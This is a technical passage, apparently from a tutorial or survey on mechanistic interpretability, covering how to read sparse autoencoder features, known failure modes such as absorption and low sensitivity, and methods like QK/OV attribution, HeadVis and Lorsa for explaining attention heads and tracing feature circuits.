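| Average activation where active | 3.1 | 0.26 |

The last row is the average over all sentences divided by the share of sentences where the feature is active. The two features have similar overall averages, but feature 26371 is usually inactive and fairly strong when active, while feature 8905 is weakly active on most reviews. Feature 26371 is therefore more likely to represent a single concept. McDougall and colleagues found that less frequent features tend to be slightly easier to interpret, and that a strong penalty could eliminate features active on more than 10% of tokens.

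To find out what the feature responds to, the analyst can go through its page in this order:

1. **Read the strongest examples.** Each is a short piece of text with the activation marked on every token. The marked token matters more than the topic of the passage, because a feature that is active on "not" in ten bad reviews may represent negation rather than criticism.

2. **Compare them with weaker examples.** Feature 26371 has an average of about 3 when active, so examples near that value are more typical than the record ones. If the strongest examples all call a film "dull" and the weaker ones mention a dull knife, the feature probably tracks the word and not the opinion.

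3. **Check the promoted and suppressed tokens.** This list comes from multiplying the feature's output direction by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens. If one unit of a feature raises "are" by 0.3 and lowers "is" by 0.2, an activation of 4 adds 2.0 to the agreement score. In early layers the list may look random even for an important feature, because later blocks use the feature before it affects the answer.

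4. **Treat the automatic description as a guess.** A language model writes it from examples, so it is a summary of the first step and not separate evidence.

5. **Test new text.** For feature 26371, the analyst could try reviews that express the same opinion in different words, and sentences that use the same words without an opinion. For an agreement circuit, the natural test is "The parents of the boy" against "The parent of the boy", with a note of the token where the activations differ.

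The number of examples available limits the first two steps. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Neuronpedia's pages for Gemma Scope draw on 36,864 segments of 128 tokens, or 4.7 million tokens. A feature that is active on one token in a million would have about five examples.

Changing a feature's activation gives stronger evidence of what the feature does than reading a description of it. The Qwen Team studied a Qwen3 response to an English prompt that was partly in Chinese. They ranked features by their activation on that response and found that feature 6159, which they associate with Chinese text, was highly active. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. This suggests that the feature's direction influenced the choice of language, though a single chosen example doesn't show how reliably the method works.

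### Descriptions based on the strongest examples

Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4o-mini writes Neuronpedia's descriptions for Gemma Scope, using the text that activates each feature most strongly. If weaker activations have a different cause, the description will leave it out. This matters in circuit analysis because the feature may be only weakly active on the prompt under study.

A high interpretability score doesn't rule out the problem. To compute the score, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of a feature's strongest examples and asked it to describe the feature. Another copy of the model then used the description to predict whether the feature activates on each of 100 texts, 50 that activate it and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the fraction of correct predictions, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

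A feature that is active on mentions of watermelons might have the description "fruit". All 50 activating texts mention fruit, so the model gets them right. If two of the 50 random texts mention other fruit, the model gets those wrong, but the score is still 0.98. Random texts are too easy for testing whether a description is too broad. Texts about melons, pineapples and watermelon-coloured dresses would test this better.

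### Features that miss cases

Examples where a feature is active don't show the cases where it should be active but isn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for these cases in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, without a description of the feature, and asked for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

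They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't seem to explain this, because human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples.

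The 6% figure may be optimistic. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features at this width because they were rare or stopped responding when the examples were shortened. The researchers acknowledge that this may favour simple features.

A dictionary's settings also affect how reliable its features are. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether features stayed active when the text was paraphrased. They varied k and the width separately, and looked in particular at rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

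| k | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 |
| 64 | 0.591 |
| 128 | 0.497 |

Over the same range, the reconstruction error of the widest SAE fell from 1.35 to 0.89. The dictionary with the best reconstruction therefore had the least reliable rare features. With a larger k, many features have scores close to the cut-off, and a small change in wording can change which of them are active. Width changed the average by only 1.9 percentage points. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs, but their Gemma Scope dictionaries had between 65,000 and a million features, while the widest one here had 12,288. Some of the losses may also be correct, since a feature that tracks a particular word should switch off when the paraphrase replaces that word.

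A feature with low sensitivity can be missing from the circuit for one prompt even though the model's computation is much the same. An analyst comparing circuits across prompts could mistake the missing feature for a change of mechanism.

### Splitting, absorption and different training runs

Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have a "mathematics" feature where a larger one has features for algebra, geometry and statistics. Each may be interpretable, but the circuit changes. If the mathematics feature had an effect of 0.6 and its replacements have effects of 0.2 each, a cut-off of 0.3 would keep the original but remove all three replacements.

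Absorption is harder to notice. Tian and colleagues mention a "math" feature that fails to activate on some text because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose text about algebra contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, m for mathematics and a for algebra, so that x = m + a. A dictionary could represent it in either of these ways:

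| Active features | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Mathematics" (m) and "algebra" (a) | 0 | 2λ |
| "Algebra" only, with direction (m + a)/√2 and activation √2 | 0 | λ |

The second dictionary reconstructs the text equally well at half the penalty. Its mathematics feature still looks fine on geometry examples, but it doesn't activate on algebra, even though the model represents mathematics there. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the general concept of mathematics on algebra prompts. Matryoshka training discourages this failure to activate, because a small group that contains "mathematics" but not "algebra" can reconstruct m only by activating "mathematics".

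He, Wang and colleagues found that, at the same L0, their attention SAEs with 65k features preserved the model's performance less consistently than those with 16k. They suspect feature splitting and absorption, but didn't test this explanation directly.

Two training runs with the same data can also produce different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting weights among the known problems of SAEs, and note that sparse dictionaries aren't mathematically guaranteed to have a unique solution. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra training runs for one combination of width and L0 at selected layers. An analyst can compare directions to find each important feature's closest match in another run. A match with a cosine similarity of 0.95 suggests that the feature doesn't depend on the starting weights. If the best match is 0.4, a claim about that feature is hard to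 defend, although a group of features might still cover the same information in both runs.

### SAEs on random transformers

If SAE features reflect what a model has learned, an SAE trained on an untrained model should presumably do much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on models at the start of training, and on trained models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they gave a trained model random vectors in place of its token embeddings, with a new vector each time a token occurred.

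Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features from each SAE and was then tested on whether it could use the descriptions to tell correctly marked activating tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The gap between trained and random transformers was larger in small models.

The activations of a transformer with random weights still identify the input token, so an SAE can find interpretable features for single words. Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few.

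Given this result, a high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned. Features of trained models may still be meaningful, and the difference in later layers is evidence that some of them reflect learning. A reasonable check for a single feature is whether it responds to different words with the same meaning or only to one token.

### Dictionaries with random parts

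Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One baseline fixed the output directions at random values and trained only the encoder. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the thresholds and output directions. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each output direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

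The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The editing score measures whether swapping features can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
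| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. When Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best identified a concept such as sentiment or programming language, even fully frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

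The soft-frozen results are the most striking, but that baseline is less random than the label "near random" suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about the model's real directions. The fully frozen versions are stricter baselines, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing.

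Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43% in the same setting and 99.9% when every direction was equally common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because 20 active directions in 100 dimensions is far more crowded than 100 active directions in 2,304 dimensions.

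Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves. They didn't test transcoders. Their baselines are a useful comparison for circuit work. If a frozen dictionary gives a circuit as small and faithful as the one from a learned dictionary, the learned features have added little to that result.

### Knockoffs and false discoveries

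An analyst who searches 32,768 features for a link to sentiment will find some by luck. Enkhbayar's method, which uses model-X knockoffs, tries to limit the share of such false discoveries:

1. Take the 512 features with the highest average activation on the film reviews.
2. Create an artificial copy of each one, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with the other features as the originals do, but contain no extra information about whether a review is positive.
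3. Train a classifier on the features and their copies together.
4. For each feature, subtract the size of the copy's coefficient from the size of the original's to get a score W.

A feature with no information of its own should score below its copy as often as above it, so the number of strongly negative W scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. Enkhbayar set a 10% target for false discoveries and kept the 129 features with W of at least 0.158. For this cut-off to meet the target, no more than 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3%. Feature 26371 scored 1.289 and feature 8905 scored 1.553, so both passed easily. A feature can evidently be active on most reviews and still carry information about sentiment.

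The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations. A rejected feature may represent grammar or film titles well. It may even represent sentiment, if another feature already provides the same information. Feature splitting makes this overlap likely, because features for "dull" and "boring" could each look unnecessary when the other is present.

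The 10% limit also depends on how well the copies imitate real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for a feature like 26371 that is exactly zero on 95% of the sentences. The classifier also predicts the review's label rather than the model's output, so a feature that passes may still have no effect on the output, and finding out requires ablating it.

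## Explaining an attention head by the features it reads and writes

An attention pattern may show that a head attends from the final "to" to "Mary", but it doesn't show which properties of the two positions caused this, or which part of the vector at "Mary" the head copied. The features in a feature dictionary help answer both questions because a head's calculations can be split into sums over them.

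### The attention score as a sum over pairs of features

A head's attention weights come from a score for each token, which the softmax function converts into a weight. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

score = x_q · W_QK · x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream vector at the query position, where the head writes, and x_k is the vector at the key position, which it might read from. W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE for the residual stream expresses each vector as a sum of active features, a bias and an error term. If the query features have activations f and directions d, and the key features have activations g and directions u, multiplying out gives

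score = Σ f_i · g_j · (d_i · W_QK · u_j) + terms that involve a bias or an error

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. If each side has 50 active features, a bias and an error, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms, which the analyst sorts by size. The terms add up to the exact score as long as the rescaling factors stay fixed, but those that contain an error have no label on at least one side.

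Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" seem to combine two rules of thumb, one that favours any name and one that favours the names of aunts and uncles. The table shows how that could work, using invented weights and activations, with the activations in brackets.

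| Query feature at the second "Aunt" | Key feature "first name" (4) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Name expected" (2) | 2 × 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| "Aunt or uncle" (3) | 3 × 4 × (−0.05) = −0.6 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

The score for "Sally" is 4.0, and three quarters of it comes from the bottom right cell. If the prompt also mentioned a neighbour called Tom, his name might have the first-name feature at the same strength but not the aunt-or-uncle feature, which would give it a score of 1.0. With only these two tokens to attend to, the head would put 95% of its attention on "Sally". Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" would leave both scores at 1.0, and the head would attend to the two names equally.

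The table explains the score but not the final weight, which also depends on every other token. If a third token scored 6, the weight on "Sally" would drop from 95% to 12% without any change in the table. Kamath and colleagues can also list the terms for competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find which competitors matter. Many models also rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the same pair of features can contribute a different amount to the score depending on how far apart the tokens are.

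The bracketed dot products in the formula depend only on the weights, so one could calculate them in advance for every pair of features. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a LessWrong post, describes an early attempt at this for layer 13 of a Gemma 2 model. With 16,384 features, each head has about 268 million pairs, most of which may never occur together. Attribution on a particular prompt keeps the list manageable because it includes only active features.

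### The output as a sum over value and output features

Once a head has put a weight a on a token, it multiplies the vector there by the OV matrix. The same trick works again. An active value feature at the attended token, with activation g_j and direction u_j, contributes this much along the direction v_t of an output feature:

a · g_j · (u_j · W_OV · v_t)

Suppose the head's attention to "Sally" is 0.95, and "Sally" has the value features "the name Sally" with activation 5 and "first name" with activation 4. If "the name Sally" has a weight of 0.6 towards the output feature "say Sally", it contributes 0.95 × 5 × 0.6 = 2.85 to that feature. If "first name" has a weight of 0.2 towards "say a name", it contributes 0.95 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.76. The feature "name of an aunt or uncle" may contribute nothing to the output, even though it was the main reason the head attended to "Sally". A head can therefore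 attend to a token because of one property and copy another, and the attention pattern is the same whichever property it copies.

Several heads often carry information between the same two tokens, so Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading" for each one by multiplying the product above by the output feature's activation. They compare features only in adjacent layers, because the number of possible routes grows quickly with distance. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route can at each layer pass through any one of the 12 heads or skip attention, so there are 13³ = 2,197 routes through three layers.

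### What the features showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Changing a feature tests whether it directs attention. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally", but only where certain heads calculated their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. They had to change 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

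The method also supported an earlier guess about antonyms. Given the French for "the opposite of 'small' is", the model answers "grand". A small group of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large", and their attention scores depend partly on an "opposite" feature at the query position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model began to predict words meaning "small", such as "faible".

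Kamath and colleagues found that when the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit together, and another group does so if they don't. In the first group, the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowers it. The signs are reversed in the second group. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

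The same heads help to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. At "23", a feature for numbers that are five apart interacts with "5" in the sum. The model may therefore check the answer without adding the numbers first. The evidence comes from only a few prompts, and Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary.

### HeadVis and the rhyming head

A head that seems to check facts about bananas may do something different on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a tool, also called HeadVis, that lets the analyst start with a head instead of a prompt. The first screen plots every head by measures such as its layer or its induction score. The induction score is the average attention a head pays to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Heads with extreme values are good starting points. The analyst then looks at a head's attention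 on many passages of ordinary text, and finally runs QK and OV attribution on a pair of tokens.

One of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku looked at first like a standard induction head. But in a poem it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The largest QK term paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest OV term mapped a "line break" feature to a "say a line break" feature. The head therefore matches sounds instead of tokens, but copies as an ordinary induction head does. An analyst could not tell from the attention pattern alone whether the QK or the OV half was unusual.

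### Three behaviours in the line-width head

Another head, in an early layer, was already known for helping the model to keep track of the width of a line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does three unrelated things:

- It attends from a line break to the previous line break, which was the known behaviour.
- It joins the two tokens of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
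- It joins the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

Different tokens can still produce similar vectors inside the head, so the head might have represented the three behaviours in the same way. To check, Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. They treat plots of these directions as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may have little effect on the attention score.

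Attribution for the years gave the obvious pair of features, "1" and the three digits after it. This suggests that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this cut-off. Each attribution is correct for its own prompt, but a rule based on a few of them can still be wrong, so it's worth testing the rule on a full range of inputs when that is easy.

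### The answer-selection head

Kamath and colleagues traced how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Some heads attend to the right option because its tokens have a "correct answer" feature, then copy the option's letter. To test this, the researchers weakened the feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one.

Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The principal component plots showed no clusters. Attribution was more useful, showing that in sentiment classification, dialogue and multiple choice, when the model was about to repeat something, the head attended to content already marked as relevant and copied it.

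But the features differed from case to case, so this could be one behaviour or many with the same form. Luger and colleagues therefore looked for features that become similar to the "correct answer" feature after multiplication by the head's key matrix. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a head that reads only the first coordinate gets the same value from both. In the real head, the closest features were other markers of relevant content, although they were almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. When they repeated the analysis for the line-width head's year features, they found only other features about years.

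Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

### The head that attends to the odd one out

The last of the four heads attends mostly between places, but also involves some people and sports teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, and not to Modrić, who did.

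Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This is because, after subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

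The head is better described as suppressing attention to the matching cities than as detecting the foreign one. Suppose the only tokens are four matching cities that each score −2 and a foreign city that scores 0. Softmax would give the foreign city a weight of 1 / (1 + 4e⁻²), or about 65%, even though nothing raised its score.

The head's attention was less clear on ordinary text. In one passage it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution explained this where the tokens alone could not, because the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambia feature at "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attends from "a" to that name and found one in an earlier layer. Its OV circuit writes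 the same Zambia features at "a" that the later head reads there. This is K-composition, in which one head's output becomes part of another head's key.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head suppresses places that belong together. Replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, gave 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention from "Ivory". Luger and colleagues also saw examples with no places, and others where every place was from the same region, and they don't claim to fully explain the head.

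Anyone can browse the heads of Gemma 3 1B in the online version of HeadVis. The two functions that mattered most here were typing in new sentences and ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The released code includes neither, so an analyst has to build them.

### Finding query and key directions without a dictionary

Luger and colleagues found the geometry of countries and cities without using any learned features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) turn a similar comparison into a general method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They pair queries with keys that match on one property, such as category, and with keys that don't match on it but are otherwise the same. For each group, they average the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, then subtract one group's table of averages from the other's.

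Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, and the first is +1 or −1 depending on the category. The averages might be

matching: (1, 0; 0, 0.5)  not matching: (−1, 0; 0, 0.5)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The difference is (2, 0; 0, 0). The unrelated 0.5 cancels, and what remains shows that the category uses one direction on each side.

In a small attention head trained on artificial data, the method found the right number of directions for each of two properties, provided the head had enough dimensions for both. With too few dimensions, the properties overlapped and the estimates were inaccurate. Swapping two tokens' coordinates along the directions for both properties moved all the attention from one token to the other. Lee and colleagues then found such directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, for example in heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list.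 They can also calculate how much of an attention score the known directions explain. However, the analyst has to decide in advance which property to look for, and the model may not represent that property as a single unit.

Singular value decomposition splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions without needing a dictionary or a chosen property, as in the prompt-specific circuits of Franco and colleagues. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines in a toy model whether those directions match the features that make a head attend. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes the directions automatically and finds several interpretations in one head. Removing a direction tests its description. In one example, the removal damaged the attention to an earlier "pumpkin", as expected from the description.

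### Attention-output SAEs and the word "and"

These methods all explain one head at a time, whereas an attention-output SAE learns features for a whole attention layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) trains its SAEs on the heads' outputs before the layer combines them, as in Gemma Scope 2. Each feature's direction then has one segment per head, and the segment's length shows roughly how much that head contributes to the feature. If two segments have lengths 0.8 and 0.6 and the rest are zero, those two heads' shares are 57% and 43%.

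In the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the SAEs had an L0 between 3 and 21 and recovered 76–99% of the loss relative to zero ablation. Kissane and colleagues judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable. Results were weaker for one layer of Gemma-2B, an older model than Gemma-2-2B, where the L0 was 90, the SAE recovered 75% of the loss, and 66% of features were judged interpretable.

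These features partly explain how the indirect object circuit represents the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had shown that the circuit passes this position along, but not how it represents it. Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of layer 5 one at a time and found three whose ablation clearly lowered the logit difference. All three respond to a repeated name, and they depend on whether its first occurrence came before or after "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" comes after "and".

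Kissane and colleagues then checked this without the SAE by patching in the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 from another prompt at the second "John". In one test, the other prompt had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but that name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zero ablation at that position. In the other test, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word "and", not just on the order of the names. They tested only one replacement word, but the result rules out a simple count of names.

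The features also helped distinguish two induction heads that had looked redundant. Head 5.5 attends to the expected token after a single matching token, while head 5.1 mostly does so only after at least two matching tokens in a row. When Kissane and colleagues shortened the match to one token in real text, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

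An attention-output SAE cannot explain why a head attends where it does, because it receives the output after attention has happened. It also uses one encoder for all heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that this mixes up what different heads do, so they give each head its own encoder in CLIP, a vision model. They used the features to find heads that read text in images. Directing attention away from the text in those heads improved accuracy by up to 46.9% on images with misleading labels and reduced ordinary accuracy by no more than about 1%. Separate encoders make it easier to identify what a head contributes, but they are poorly suited to features that exist only in the combined output of several heads.

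### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces an attention layer as a transcoder replaces an MLP. Lorsa consists of thousands of small heads trained to predict the layer's output from its input. Each head reads a single direction from the tokens it attends to and writes along a single direction. At each position, only the heads with the highest activations contribute to the output.

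| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original and Lorsa | 2.25M and 18M | 64M and 512M |

For the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to about 16 billion parameters, or twice the size of the model.

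On the prompt "36+62=", He and colleagues found that three Lorsa heads fetch each number. For the first number, one responds to values from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. For the second number, the heads respond to 38 to 63, to 55 to 99, and to numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62. No single head identifies either number, so ablating one head might make the model confuse 36 with a nearby number instead of removing the addend altogether.

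GPT-4o's descriptions predicted the behaviour of Lorsa heads about as well as that of SAE features. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Unlike an attention-output SAE, Lorsa also has its own attention patterns to examine. But heads share these patterns in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, so the heads aren't fully independent. Using fewer dimensions in the QK circuits made the predictions much worse, which suggests the reasons for attending are harder to simplify than the output.

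The new patterns differ from the original ones. When He and colleagues fixed the QK weights at the model's own values, the unexplained variance rose from about 11.2% to 12.4%. Learning new patterns therefore improves the fit, but the replacement's attention may then depend on factors the original model doesn't use. He and colleagues also found that most Lorsa heads and most attention SAE features never became active, possibly because attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes this low dimensionality as a challenge for sparse dictionaries.

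A public tool now lets users generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine interpretable attention units with transcoders for the MLPs, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

### One behaviour split into many directions

Luger and colleagues object that attention-output SAEs, Lorsa and multi-token transcoders all write each unit's output along a single direction, while an ordinary head can write along many. An induction head that copies any token might use one rule, "find what followed this token last time and repeat it", but its output for "board" points in a different direction from its output for "you". A method whose units have only one output direction must split that rule into a unit for "board", a unit for "you" and so on.

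The published results fit this objection. Kissane et al. found hundreds of "next by induction" features, each for a particular token, such as "board". He et al. list separate Lorsa heads for "you", for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations. Splitting the mechanism this way may do little harm on a single prompt, since only the relevant unit needs to appear in the circuit. It matters more when an analyst compares prompts, because the same mechanism can look like a different circuit each time the copied word changes.

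Luger and colleagues accept that single directions also have an advantage. Unrelated behaviours of one head can appear as separate units, and when several heads contribute to one behaviour, their combined output may still point in one direction.

A better method would presumably allow units with more directions where needed, but nobody knows how many that is. Luger and colleagues suggest that 2 to 6 might be enough for most behaviours, while some may need nearly as many as a full head. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that heads usually test for a pair of low-dimensional properties, but notes that some instead detect whether two tokens are identical, as the duplicate token heads in the indirect object circuit do. Such a head may not reduce to a few directions, because it can match any word with itself. Even the right unit might therefore be hard to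 describe, and Luger and colleagues would like to see one such case worked out in full.

### Polysemantic heads and superposition across heads

A head can be polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated behaviours, without superposition. A neuron writes along only one direction, so if it responds to both cats and cars, later units need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for line breaks, which later units can distinguish using that head alone. Luger and colleagues don't know whether this is true of the line-width head. They would like someone to split it into three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original.

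About 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small may be polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of its 144 heads and found closely related features in only 14. They used ablation to confirm that one of the other heads, 10.2, is polysemantic. Ablating it had a larger effect than ablating any other head in its layer, both on copying digits and on completing web addresses. But the 90% estimate could be too high if some heads resemble the answer-selection head, whose features looked unrelated until Luger and colleagues compared them inside the head.

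Superposition across heads means that one behaviour is spread over several heads and is hard to recognise in any one of them. Suppose c is the useful output and n is something unrelated. If one head writes c + n and another writes c − n, their sum is 2c, but each output is a mixture, so an analyst who examines the heads one at a time could misread both.

How often this happens in real models is uncertain. He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, and counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of the Lorsa head's output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed one, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (The main text of their paper gives the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads as about 25%, but this breakdown implies about half.) Some of these cases are probably not superposition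 in the sense above. For example, the Lorsa head for "you" comes almost equally from two heads that both perform induction, and an analyst could recognise the induction in either one.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, provide somewhat stronger evidence from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split the layer's weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the original weights, rather than approximating the layer's output. Training favours splits in which only a few parts are necessary on any input, so that removing any combination of the others does little damage. The parts they found in attention layers typically span several heads but have recognisable roles. For example, one pair detects "it" together with a form of "to be".

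A month later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example of superposition across heads in a real language model. A part that spans several heads doesn't quite qualify, since each of those heads might also make sense by itself. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in each head alone but becomes clear when an analyst looks at a few heads together.

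## Tracing a circuit made of features

QK and OV attribution show how a head connects a few features. A full feature circuit joins features from every layer into a graph that runs from the prompt to the answer. The steps for building this graph are much the same with SAEs and transcoders, but transcoders make the connections easier to calculate.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on the prompt and its counterfactual with a dictionary attached at every site. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction plus its error term leaves the output unchanged, because the two add up to the original activation. But the features are now part of the calculation, so the analyst can take gradients with respect to them.
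2. Estimate how much each feature affects the score at each token position, including features that are active on only one of the two prompts. Each error term counts as one more node.
3. Keep the nodes whose effect, positive or negative, is above a threshold.
4. Estimate the strength of the connections, or edges, between the remaining nodes.
5. Prune the weak edges, along with any nodes that no longer connect to the answer.
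6. Group the features that play the same role on this prompt.
7. Describe each group, then change its features to check that the model responds as the graph predicts.

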